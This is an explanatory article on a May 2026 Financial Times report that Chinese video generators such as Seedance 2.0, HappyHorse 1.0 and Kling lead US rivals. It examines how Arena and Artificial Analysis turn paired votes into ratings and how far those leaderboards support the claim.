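# The Financial Times report that Chinese video generators lead US rivals (May 2026)

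## What did the Financial Times report?

*Chinese AI groups pull ahead of US rivals in video generation race* is a Financial Times article of 17 May 2026 about AI systems that make video. The newspaper reported that Chinese companies, above all ByteDance and Kuaishou, had moved ahead of American ones, and that their "vast libraries of short-form video" gave them an advantage in training. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. Kuaishou runs a short-video app under its own name, which averaged 410 million daily users in 2025, according to the company's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. The newspaper treated video as an exception in the wider AI race, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still dominated language models and coding but lagged in video. It singled out three Chinese models, Kling, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0, for their scores on Arena,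 a website where the public votes on the output of AI models.

### What the tools do

A video generator is an AI model that makes short video clips on request. In text-to-video, the user supplies only a written prompt. One sample prompt in ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) describes a pairs figure-skating performance with a low shot that follows the blades, a small error by the man in a spin, a steadying look from his partner, and a synchronized jump at the end. The model has to generate everything the prompt doesn't specify, such as the skaters' faces and the light on the ice. In image-to-video, the user supplies a picture and the model animates it. In ByteDance's simpler example of this, a girl hangs up laundry and shakes out the next piece.

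The two tasks differ in difficulty. An image-to-video model starts with a picture of the people and setting and must move them plausibly while preserving their likeness, whereas a text-to-video model must also generate their appearance. Some sellers offer the two as separate products. Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V* takes only a text prompt, while its *HappyHorse 1.0 I2V* takes a reference picture and, optionally, text. Leaderboards also rank the two tasks separately, so different models can rank first on the same day.

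Early generators made silent clips, and users added sound afterwards with other software. With native audio, the model generates speech, sound effects and background noise together with the picture, which makes it easier to match a voice to moving lips or a thud to a footstep. Kuaishou added native audio to its generator with Kling 2.6, in the last quarter of 2025.

### The three models and their makers

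Kling is the oldest of the three. Kuaishou released its first version in June 2024, according to the Russian technology site vc.ru. The newest version when the article came out was Kling 3.0, which Kuaishou announced on 6 February 2026 in *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026). It makes clips of up to 15 seconds, with native audio in several languages, dialects and accents. The Financial Times wrote "Kling" without a version number. Kuaishou said that Kling's revenue for December 2025 was more than $20 million, and in the week of the article it said that it was exploring a spin-off.

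ByteDance officially released Seedance 2.0 in China in early February 2026 (Team Seedance, *Seedance 2.0*, 2026). Users can combine a written instruction with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. For example, an image can set a character's face while a video clip sets the camera movement. The output can last up to 15 seconds and contain several shots, and it has stereo sound. At launch, ByteDance listed weaknesses including unstable detail, occasional audio distortion and trouble keeping several characters consistent. Developers outside China did not get full API access until mid-April, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba to open AI video model HappyHorse for testing on Apr 27* (2026).

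HappyHorse 1.0 appeared anonymously in early April 2026 on the text-to-video leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a testing company that is separate from Arena and runs its own blind comparisons. It went straight to first place. Luz Ding reported in *Alibaba claims viral Happy Horse AI model in latest breakthrough* that Chinese investors tried to guess who had made it, and that many suspected Alibaba and pushed its shares up by as much as 8% in a day. On 10 April Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce company, confirmed that the model was its own. It came from the company's new Token Hub business group and was still in closed testing, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). CnTechPost reported that Alibaba planned to let invited business customers try the model from 27 April and to start selling it in May. HappyHorse had therefore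 barely reached paying customers when the Financial Times published its article, which included the model only because of its place on the leaderboard and quoted nobody who mentioned it.

Two of the three models have since had successors. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026, according to Liu (2026) in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*. TMTPost's Chinese article on falling video prices, *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, reports that Kuaishou began testing Kling 4.0 on 28 September, with clips of up to 30 seconds.

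### What the newspaper claimed, and on whose word

The Financial Times supported its claim that Chinese video generators lead US rivals with one named measurement, Arena's ranking of video models. It wrote that Kling, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0 "all scored highly" in the ranking. Arena began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was originally called LMArena because its early work compared language models, and it dropped the "LM" because the platform had expanded beyond them. The encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)* dates the announcement of the new name to 28 January 2026, a week after the company opened its video comparisons on the web.

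The newspaper wrote that the three Chinese models "scored highly", but it gave no positions, ratings or date for the ranking, and did not separate text-to-video from image-to-video. It did not say that they had beaten Google's Veo 3, which it called "also competitive" in the next paragraph. The sentence would still be true if a US model ranked above some of them. Elsewhere the newspaper wrote that "multiple usage leader boards" showed US tools behind, but it named only Arena, which counts which clip voters prefer, not how much people use a tool. It added that such votes "are viewed as more reliable" than most benchmarks, without saying who holds that view.

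The newspaper also quoted three people in support of the claim that Chinese tools are better in quality and usability. Ben Chiang founded Director AI, a start-up that makes cartoons and short dramas with these tools. He said most of the American models his company had tried were "not very good at video generation". Director AI mainly uses Kling and switches to Seedance 2.0 or to Hailuo, a generator from the start-up MiniMax, depending on the task and the cost. George Won, an independent filmmaker in Tbilisi, praised Seedance 2.0 for keeping a character's face and the lighting steady through fast camera moves, where "most AI models start to wobble or drift". Vincent Yang, who runs Firework, a supplier of video technology to shopping websites, recalled a retailer that wanted 100,000 product videos. He said AI clips had gone from "cringey and robotic" to indistinguishable from human work.

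These people are informed and their experience is useful evidence, but only Chiang compared Chinese tools with American ones. Won compared Seedance with "most AI models", which presumably include other Chinese models, and Yang compared today's AI video with that of the recent past. The only named person who directly supported the claim of a national lead in quality is therefore a customer who makes one kind of product and already relies on Chinese suppliers. The newspaper also cited unnamed "developers" for the same point, but did not say how many there were or what they had tried.

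Chiang was also the main named source on refusals. He said US tools would "constantly run into errors", rejecting requests as violations of their terms without further explanation. He also said the stricter controls often made the results less realistic. Several unnamed developers and creators agreed that looser restrictions made the Chinese models easier to use. The newspaper's claim about "usability" can therefore refer to better video, fewer refusals, or both.

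The article raised two separate copyright issues. Some experts, again unnamed, argued that Chinese groups had been more aggressive in obtaining copyrighted material, which in context refers to material for training. The newspaper also reported legal threats against ByteDance because users could generate clips with characters from Marvel films and *South Park*. ByteDance promised stronger protections.

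The newspaper limited its price claim to individual creators, saying in its own voice that Chinese platforms are "often cheaper and more flexible" for them. Business customers could face higher prices and less flexibility. ByteDance had asked some US clients for about $2 million up front, according to people with knowledge of the matter, and some users had faced long waits since February because of demand for Seedance 2.0. The newspaper also noted that OpenAI had discontinued its video generator, Sora, in March, partly because of the computing cost.

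The article's main explanation for the Chinese lead is access to training footage. The newspaper argued that video models need a great deal of good footage, which is harder than text to collect in bulk from the web. Companies that own short-video apps already have it, an advantage rivals cannot easily copy. The argument is plausible, but the Financial Times made it in its own voice and quoted nobody from ByteDance or Kuaishou in support. Unnamed experts made a similar point about Google, which can draw on YouTube. Chiang, Won and Yang all use or sell video tools, so they can judge a finished clip, but their quoted remarks do not address the footage used to train the models. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a profile of Seedance 2.0 on the education site deeplearning.ai, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

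The article also names HappyHorse, which fits the explanation less neatly because it comes from Alibaba, a company known for online shopping. The article never mentions Alibaba.

### How others retold it

The Australian Financial Review reprinted Eleanor Olcott's report from Beijing a day later under a new headline, *How ByteDance and Kuaishou are using short-video data to dominate AI video* (Olcott, 2026). The new headline changed "pull ahead" to "dominate" and emphasised short-video data as the cause, which was the least documented part of the article.

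Coverage in Russian and Ukrainian changed the substance of the report. The Russian-language site vc.ru said the three models had received the highest user scores on LMArena, by then the site's old name, and credited all three to ByteDance and Kuaishou. Highload's Ukrainian article, *Китайські генератори відео обійшли американські аналоги* ("Chinese video generators have overtaken their American counterparts"), also put the models in the highest places and attributed HappyHorse to ByteDance. The two pieces share so many details, in nearly the same order, that one probably drew on the other. Both recast the newspaper's interviewees as experts on AI and content, and both described TikTok and Douyin as the platforms of ByteDance and Kuaishou, although ByteDance owns both. The mistake about HappyHorse is easy to understand, since the original named only two Chinese companies prominently and didn't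 say who made the third model.

The Greek site LiFO stayed closer to the original on rankings and kept the complaints about refusals and copyright. But it credited the data explanation to "analysts", which implied outside support that the *Financial Times* had not cited. VietTimes' Vietnamese summary correctly named Alibaba as the maker of HappyHorse and said only that the three models were in the leading group. But it changed the copyright point from aggressive conduct by Chinese companies, which the newspaper's experts had described, to stricter copyright rules that partly explained why the United States lagged. A claim about company conduct would need different evidence from a claim about what the law allows.

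The most selective account appeared in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily on 10 June. Gong (2026), in *China Pulls Ahead in AI Video Race*, repeated the passage on short-video data but left out the refusals and the copyright disputes. Gong called Kling and HappyHorse "the definitive world-building engines" and cited unspecified leaderboards as proof. Gong also added broader reasons, such as China's energy supply and its industry of very short serial dramas, which has adopted AI video on a commercial scale.

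Readers who learned of the story through these versions could reasonably believe that Chinese models had taken the top places on Arena and that experts had attributed their success to TikTok. The original article does not support either belief as stated, though either could still be true. Establishing whether Chinese generators led their American rivals in May 2026 requires checking the leaderboards and other tests. The cause of any lead is harder to establish, because footage, looser rules and the choices of US companies could each have contributed.

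## How do public votes produce a ranking of video generators?

Arena, the only leaderboard the Financial Times named, ranks video generators by having people choose between pairs of clips. Nobody at Arena grades the videos, and there is no correct answer to check them against, so a model's position depends on who votes, what they ask for, and the formula that turns many thousands of choices into one number per model.

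### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena's website logs in, opens the video section and types a prompt, such as "a nervous skater landing a jump". For image-to-video, the visitor also uploads a picture. The site picks two models at random and gives both the same request. Generation can take up to ten minutes, and the visitor is notified when the two clips are ready. The clips are not labelled with the models' names. They typically last five to eight seconds, according to Arena's help centre (Arena, 2026), and the visitor has to view both before voting. The site reveals which models made them only after the vote. Votes cast after the reveal do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

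In March 2026 each visitor could make two such requests a day and could not choose the models. The limit stops anyone from casting hundreds of votes from a single account. It also makes video votes scarcer than text votes, where prompts are unlimited. Arena removes some votes afterwards. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions a filter from September 2025 against users whose voting looks arbitrary, and the removal of duplicate video votes from January 2026.

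### From Discord to the website

Until January 2026, Arena collected its video votes on Discord, a chat service. Other members of the server could see a person's prompt and the resulting clips, and vote on them too. Arena then opened the comparisons on its website. It wrote that Discord had limited who could take part, and that scores might change as people wrote prompts in more languages and of other kinds. It merged the website's votes into the ranking on 21 January. On 10 March it announced that only the person who wrote a prompt could now vote on the resulting clips.

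People who write a prompt know what they wanted from it. Someone who asked for a nervous skater will notice if she looks serene, while a bystander may just pick the prettier clip. But each pair of clips now gets only one opinion, whereas on Discord it could get several. The voters are also still volunteers, from students to developers according to Arena, so they may not share the priorities of a film-maker or an advertiser.

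LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026) had 111,314 votes on 12 January, when voting still took place on Discord. Arena reported 160,923 votes on 27 January and 420,893 on 12 May, five days before the Financial Times article. Neither Seedance 2.0 nor HappyHorse 1.0 was on Arena's text-to-video board of 6 March, so nearly all their votes came from prompt authors on the website, while the ratings of some older American rivals still included votes from bystanders on Discord.

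### From votes to ratings

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Instead it fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for comparing things in pairs. Each video generator gets a rating R, and the probability that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

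Software then searches for the ratings that would make the votes people cast most probable. The results look like chess Elo ratings, and many people call them that.

On Arena's text-to-video board of 12 May 2026, ByteDance's best model had a rating of 1457 and Google's best had 1372. The difference, R_B − R_A, is −85. Dividing by 400 gives −0.2125, and 10 to that power is about 0.613. Voters should therefore prefer ByteDance's clip in 1/1.613, or about 62%, of comparisons. That is a clear lead, but someone who tried both models on a few prompts could easily prefer Google's. With ratings of 1510 and 1498, the same calculation gives 52%, an advantage few users would notice.

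The formula also estimates how models would compare if voters have never seen them side by side. If A beats B 62% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time, then A is 170 points above C and should win 73% of their comparisons. This works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. That may not hold for video. One generator may be best at dialogue, another at fast action and a third at cartoons, so that each beats one of the others on the prompts that suit it. The fit still gives each generator a single rating, averaged over whatever people happened to request. If more visitors start asking for talking faces, ratings can change even though the models haven't.

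Some models also appear in far more comparisons than others. By 12 May, a single model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had appeared in 108,058 comparisons, about a quarter of the total, and Alibaba's HappyHorse in 6,266. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's leaderboard policy at the time, allows extra appearances for new and leading models. Arena states there that it reweights the votes to keep these differences from biasing the scores.

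### How certain is a rank?

Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so Arena lists a margin of error beside it. ByteDance's model was rated 1457, plus or minus 9 points, for a confidence interval of 1448 to 1466. HappyHorse was rated 1435, also plus or minus 9, so its interval ended at 1444, just below the start of ByteDance's. Google's best model had a margin of 11 and an interval of 1361 to 1383, which overlapped with the intervals of the next five models. The last of these was the xAI model in eighth place, whose interval reached 1364. The ninth model's interval ended at 1360, just below the start of Google's.

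Arena expresses these overlaps as a "rank spread", the range of positions a model could plausibly hold. In May the top two models each had a spread of a single place, first and second, while Google's best model had a spread of third to eighth. On a board from early September, by contrast, two models scored 1515 and 1511, with margins of 15 and 10. Five models had spreads that included first place, so the votes didn't support naming a single winner.

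More votes usually narrow a model's margin of error, though not in a fixed proportion. In May, a model with 1,193 votes had a margin of 27 points, while models with more than 10,000 votes had margins between 7 and 15. But the margin reflects only chance variation in the votes. If Arena's visitors as a group like glossy pictures and dramatic music, another 100,000 votes will make the scores more precise but won't correct for that taste.

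Arena lists a new model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also labelled models it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse had this label when *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gave their text-to-video ratings as 1460 and 1444. By 12 May, the ratings had fallen slightly to 1457 and 1435.

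The rules on which models may enter have also changed. HappyHorse was on Arena's video-editing board by 14 April, while Alibaba still had it in closed testing. The policy of 30 April allowed such early listings if the developer publicly promised a release within two weeks. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires that models be available to the "global public". This affects Chinese companies in particular because they sometimes launch in China first, as ByteDance did with Seedance 2.0.

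### How Artificial Analysis does it

Artificial Analysis also shows people two unnamed clips and fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices, but it writes the prompts itself instead of leaving them to visitors, as Arena does. As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes 1,000 prompts for text-to-video with sound and 500 for silent clips, with sets of the same sizes for image-to-video. The prompts cover ten uses, such as advertising and live-action film, and abilities such as physics, camera control and lip sync. For text-to-video, the company draws evenly from the combinations of use and ability, so an animated phone interface counts for as much as a film scene. On Arena, the weight of each subject depends on how often visitors ask for it.

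Clips with sound have their own leaderboard, so voters never compare them with silent ones. The company sets them all to the same loudness so that no model wins by being louder. It asks every model for ten seconds of widescreen video at 1080p, or the nearest setting the model supports.

The largest difference is in who votes. Artificial Analysis once counted votes from the public. Visitors can still vote on its site, but their votes no longer affect any video rating. The company now relies on "validated private evaluators", a pool it describes only as large. They must play each clip for at least eight seconds, and the company asks them to wear headphones for clips with sound. Beside the clips, they see short hints about what to look for. In the text-to-video tests, about one comparison in five is a check on the evaluator, with an answer that nearly everyone agrees on. If an evaluator fails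 the checks, the company discards all the votes from that session. This should remove people who click at random, but it might also favour evaluators whose taste is close to the consensus.

Artificial Analysis made the change in stages. According to *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, its image-to-video board from October 2026, ratings for silent clips still included public votes from before 1 January 2026, while ratings for clips with sound used only private evaluators. The company was then preparing new image-to-video prompts, which were in use by December. In October it also revised its statistics to include the uncertainty in opponents' ratings in each model's confidence interval. It says the intervals may still be slightly too narrow because the calculation treats every vote as independent, even when one person cast several.

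If the January cut-off already applied in the spring, HappyHorse's first place in April came more from paid or recruited evaluators than from the public. Artificial Analysis's ratings also can't be compared directly with Arena's, because each company chooses where its scale begins. *Where models stand*, a collection of leaderboards by the AI company Reka, listed HappyHorse at 1368 and Seedance 2.0 at 1271 on Artificial Analysis. Arena had them at 1435 and 1457, which doesn't mean that its voters liked both models better. Adding 500 points to every rating on a board would leave all its predictions unchanged. Artificial Analysis now sets its scale by fixing one version of Kling 3.0 at 1000.

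Even ratings from the same company may not be comparable over time. Seedance 2.0 was rated 1191 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August 2026 and 1121 in October. The August rating used 15,007 votes and the October rating used 2,799, so the count had restarted, and the drop is not evidence that the model got worse.

The gaps within each board are better compared as win rates. HappyHorse's 97-point lead over Seedance on Artificial Analysis corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. On Arena, Seedance led by 22 points, an expected win rate of 53%. The two boards used nearly the same formula but ranked the models in opposite order, which suggests that the choice of voters and prompts can matter as much as the model.

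### What a few seconds can show

A person watching two short clips can spot a hand with six fingers or a skater whose blade passes through the ice. They can also tell whether a clip matches the prompt and whether the voice is in sync with the lips. These parts of quality are hard to measure with a formula.

Some things that matter to people who use these tools for work barely affect the vote. Arena's voters typically see eight seconds at most and those at Artificial Analysis see ten, less than Seedance 2.0 or Kling 3.0 can produce. Neither test shows whether a character keeps the same face through the forty clips of a short drama. Arena's visitors can upload only one picture, so they can't try giving Seedance a combination of images, video and sound. Voters also judge only one attempt by each model at a time, so a model that makes one superb clip and three unusable ones may do well in single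 comparisons, even though a studio would have to pay for all four.

Sound could have a large effect on Arena's rankings, because the site compares models that produce sound with models that don't. A voter may reasonably prefer a plain clip with convincing crowd noise to a better-looking silent one, so a win doesn't necessarily mean better pictures. Artificial Analysis can separate picture quality from sound because it has separate leaderboards for silent clips.

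Resolution seems to matter less, at least between good models. In February 2026 Arena added 1080p versions of Google's Veo 3.1 with sound. The best of these scored 1381 on the 6 March leaderboard. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI benchmarks, also reported this score. Older versions of Veo 3.1 with sound scored 1371 and 1366. The margins of error were between 11 and 16 points, so the votes did not show that viewers preferred the sharper picture.

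An output's position on the screen can also affect votes. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in some of its text comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and it corrected the ratings for text and several other categories, but not video. If video voters do the same and the site assigns sides at random, the bias pulls every win rate towards 50% and makes the best models look closer together than they are, but it doesn't favour any company. Artificial Analysis randomises the sides.

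Refusals are harder to deal with, and they matter for the Financial Times article because its main named source complained about them. A post on Google's developer forum, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, describes jobs that finish without an error but return only a note about the audio and safety filters instead of a video. Neither Arena's voting instructions nor its leaderboard policy covers this case. Since visitors must view both clips before voting, a refused prompt probably produces no vote.

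How a ranking treats refused prompts could change ratings a good deal. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses a tenth of all prompts. If those prompts are excluded, the models tie. If each refusal counts as a loss, the stricter model wins only 45% of the time and falls 35 points behind. For refusals counted as losses to explain the whole 85-point gap between ByteDance and Google, Google's model would have to refuse about a quarter of prompts. Artificial Analysis does state a rule in its description of video editing. When a model declines some prompts, for instance because they show real people or copyrighted material, Artificial Analysis rates it only on the prompts it completed and discloses this in a note. Under a rule like that, refusing prompts doesn't lower a model's rating.

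### Do developers optimise for the votes?

According to the Financial Times, people trust such votes because AI labs optimise their models for most other benchmarks. A developer can train a model on the questions in a fixed test, but not on prompts that people have yet to write. Developers can still optimise for voters' taste, and at least one has done so with a language model. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference".

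Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed 2 million comparisons on Arena's chatbot leaderboard, covering 243 language models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

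Their main objection was that Arena let developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and then publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Because every rating is partly luck, the highest of several scores will on average be above the score of a single version, even if all the versions are equally good. The difference grows with the number of versions.

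To test this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059. The amount a developer could gain by submitting many versions is less clear. From simulations, Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

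They also found that some developers received far more of Arena's data than others. By their estimate, Google had 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Arena disputed most of this. It replied that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It called the simulated gains arbitrary because their size depended on how much variation the critics had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new people voted. By the formula above, an 11-point lead raises the expected win rate from 50% to 51.6%. Arena also pointed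 out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the 112% figure does not measure a gain on the live leaderboard.

Arena answered that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped. They did, so the two scores are no evidence that the copies differ. But this hardly answers the objection, since a developer allowed to keep the higher score would have gained 17 points by luck alone. Arena's point about new votes is stronger, because a score raised by luck should fall as votes come in after release. New votes won't correct for the choice of a version that suited the voters' taste, though. Arena considers such a choice legitimate because it helps developers find their best model, which is reasonable if the voters want what other users want. Willison thought that Arena's first response had skipped the question of picking the best score and hiding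 the rest.

LMArena changed some practices. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) stated that all developers may test several versions, and introduced the preliminary label. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every score and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time. The April 2026 policy included neither, and Arena still sent private test results only to the developer. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to customers that include AI companies, and has announced annualised revenue of $100 million. Some of the companies it ranks may therefore be its customers. This doesn't prove favouritism, but it makes outside audits more valuable.

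### From chatbots to video

Singh and colleagues did not study video, and only some of their findings, including those on private testing, apply to it. When Arena added video to its website, it told visitors that they might come across future models under code names. The number of versions each video company has tested this way is unknown. The margins of error on the video leaderboard are wide enough that a developer with many entries could gain by luck there too. Arena's estimate of 11 points, and even the 38-point gap between Cohere's two candidates, are much smaller than the 85-point gap between ByteDance and Google in May. Picking the best-scoring version could more easily account for the 22-point gap between Seedance and HappyHorse.

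Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 language models, which weakens the chain of comparisons on which the ratings depend. Arena seems to have done the same with older video models. The only model from the start-up Pika had 5,728 votes in May and 5,727 in September, so Arena was evidently no longer showing it, and models that arrived in the summer can be compared with it only through other models. This makes long-term progress harder to measure, but has little effect on the ranking of current models that are still shown against each other.

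The disadvantage of open-weight models is mostly irrelevant here, because proprietary models held the first 27 places on the May text-to-video board. The 112% gain came from text questions, so it doesn't carry over to video. A video company could still use voters' choices for preference tuning, which means training a model further towards the outputs people prefer. Arena's policy provides for sharing data from private tests with the developers of the tested models.

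Companies outside China can use these practices too. On the chatbot board, American developers ran the most private tests and had the largest shares of the data. If the same was true of video, private testing would have made the Chinese lead on Arena look smaller than it was.

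## Did Chinese generators lead the rankings in May 2026, and do they still?

Two Chinese models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0, ranked first and second on Arena's text-to-video board five days before the Financial Times published its article, and no American model was close to them. Kling, the third model the newspaper named, was 19th. Google took first place on that board less than four weeks after the article and still held it at the end of November. The image-to-video rankings have stayed closer, and Chinese models now fill most of the places just below Google's best model.

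### Before May

On 12 December 2025, models from Google and OpenAI held the first six places on Arena's text-to-video board. Google's best model was rated 1383, and the best Chinese model, from Alibaba, was seventh with 1290. With that gap, voters should prefer Google's clip in about 63% of comparisons. Kuaishou's best entry was tenth and ByteDance's was 16th.

By 27 January Google and OpenAI were tied at 1370, xAI had entered in fourth place, and ByteDance had climbed to ninth with Seedance 1.5 Pro. American models still held nine of the first ten places on Arena's 6 March board. The exception, in eighth place, was Wan 2.6, from Alibaba's other line of video models, which Arena lists separately from HappyHorse. Wan 2.6 was rated 1347, plus or minus 17, against 1381 for Google's best model, and its plausible rank ranged from third to tenth. At least one Chinese company had therefore caught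 up with the middle of the American group before Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse joined the board.

The shift that the Financial Times described was new on Arena, but Chinese models had reached first place on Artificial Analysis at least seven months earlier. In October 2025 Kling AI (2025), Kuaishou's video business, announced that Kling 2.5 Turbo led Artificial Analysis's text-to-video and image-to-video boards, ahead of Google's Veo 3. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, written soon after Seedance 2.0 came out, noted that Chinese models had repeatedly been at or near the top of Artificial Analysis over the previous couple of years.

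The same Kling model did much worse on Arena. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which copied Arena's tables in February, lists Kling 2.5 Turbo 14th for text-to-video, with a rating of 1221. Sound probably explains much of the difference, because Kling 2.5 Turbo made silent clips and Arena ranks those alongside clips with sound. In the February table, Veo 3 scored 1340 with audio and 1256 without, and its faster version scored 1350 and 1251. Sound added 84 to 99 points, about as much as ByteDance's lead over Google in May. In image-to-video, it added 66 to 77 points.

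But Kling 2.5 Turbo was also about 35 points behind the silent version of Veo 3, which it had beaten on Artificial Analysis in October. Sound can't explain that gap, which may come from the different voters and prompts or from the months between the two rankings.

### HappyHorse's anonymous debut

Seedance 2.0 reached first place on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video board at the start of April and kept it for five days, until HappyHorse, still anonymous, replaced it on the evening of Tuesday 7 April. Machine Heart's *HappyHorse 1.0 Tops AI Video Ranking, Leaving Seedance 2.0 74 Points Behind* gave HappyHorse's rating as 1347. A 74-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than some of the coverage implied. The lead stood out because only about 70 points separated second place from 19th.

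That ranking was for silent clips, and HappyHorse only tied with Seedance on clips with sound, Caixin reported. When Alibaba claimed the model on 10 April, the team behind it announced the news from a new X account, and Alibaba's main account reposted it, according to Blockport's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Rankings*. The secrecy drew attention to the model but can't have changed the votes, because the comparisons are blind.

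Later in the spring, the two Chinese models held the top two places on six boards at once. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that HappyHorse led three of Artificial Analysis's four boards, with Seedance second. On the fourth, for image-to-video with sound, Seedance had 1182 and HappyHorse 1168, and the next model was more than 75 points behind. Seedance also narrowly led HappyHorse on both of Arena's boards. Both sites therefore ranked the two models above every US model. This agreement is the best evidence in the rankings for the newspaper's claim, because the sites use different prompts and mostly different voters.

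### What changed between March and May

Two new Chinese models, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse, entered Arena's text-to-video board above all the others between 6 March and 12 May. Without them, American companies would still have held the first seven places on 12 May. The American models had not got worse over that period, with Google's best rating barely moving from 1381 to 1372, and most of the existing Chinese models had not improved.

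The seven American entries, third to ninth in May, overstate how many good American generators there were, because five were versions of Google's Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 that differed in speed or resolution. The other two were OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and xAI's Grok Imagine Video. Wan 2.6 was tenth. The board gives only company names, so these model names come from matching its ratings and vote counts to the February table, which does name the models.

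Sora 2 Pro was fourth in May, although OpenAI had already announced that it would shut Sora down. By mid-November it had dropped to 13th, after ten newer models passed it. Its rating had barely changed, from 1368 to 1367, so voters still liked it about as much relative to the older models.

### Where was Kling?

Kling's best entry ranked 19th of 39 on the May board, with a rating of 1221. Google's best model was 151 points ahead, so voters should prefer it to Kling's in about 70% of comparisons. By itself, this result contradicts the newspaper's statement that Kling "scored highly".

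However, the four Kling entries were old models. The entry in 19th place, with 2,104 votes, matches Kling 2.5 Turbo in the February table, which had the same rating and margin of error and 2,052 votes. The same method identifies the entry in 20th place as Kling 2.6 Pro, the one in 23rd as Kling O1 Pro and the one in 31st as Kling 2.1 Master. This is consistent with Arena's changelog, which records Kling 2.5 Turbo joining the text-to-video board in October 2025, Kling 2.6 Pro in December and Kling O1 Pro in January. Arena added Kling 3.0 Pro on 26 February, but only for image-to-video.

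Kling 3.0, the version on sale when the article came out, was therefore missing from the text-to-video board. The 19th place belonged to a model that was seven months old, and its entry barely changed between February and May, gaining only about 50 votes. Kling 2.6 Pro had 60,034 votes, so its rating is a firmer estimate of how the older models stood, but it was almost the same, at 1219.

Image-to-video is a fairer test. Arena (2026) ranked Kling's best entry ninth on 6 March, with a rating of 1334, plus or minus 11. This must be Kling 3.0 Pro, because no Kling model in the February table had more than 1290. It was behind six American entries, the best rated 1404, and behind models from Alibaba and from Shengshu, the Chinese maker of Vidu. Agentpedia (2026), a developer site that copied several of Arena's tables in June, has Kling 3.0 Pro in 13th place on 23 June, with a rating in the 1350s.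 In mid-May it was probably between ninth and 13th.

Kling had its best position on Arena's video editing board, where people submit a clip and request changes. When the board opened in March, Kling o3 Pro was second to Grok Imagine Video, according to VO3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed*. HappyHorse joined on 14 April and Seedance 2.0 a week later. By 29 June both ranked above Kling, as did a new Google model, and Kling was fifth of seven. Before Google's model arrived, Kling was probably fourth of six, but a rank that high means little among so few models.

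### What Artificial Analysis's voters preferred

Kling 3.0 did well in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video tests. In a May or June version of the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse tied for first with 1211 points. Kling 3.0 Omni was third with 1099, and Google's Veo 3.1 was fourth with 1094. That five-point gap is far too small to show which was better. Kling could plausibly have ranked anywhere from third to fifth, and Veo from third to seventh.

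On the silent board, HappyHorse scored 1357, Seedance 1273 and Kling 3.0 Pro 1250. The highest-scoring American model was Grok Imagine Video, with 1233. Kling's 17-point lead over it corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons between the two.

| Board | Seedance 2.0 | HappyHorse 1.0 | Best Kling entry | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text-to-video, 12 May | 1st (1457) | 2nd (1435) | 19th (1221), Kling 2.5 Turbo | 3rd (1372), Google |
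| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound, May or June | joint 1st (1211) | joint 1st (1211) | 3rd (1099), Kling 3.0 Omni | 4th (1094), Google |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video without sound, May or June | 2nd (1273) | 1st (1357) | 3rd (1250), Kling 3.0 Pro | 4th (1233), xAI |

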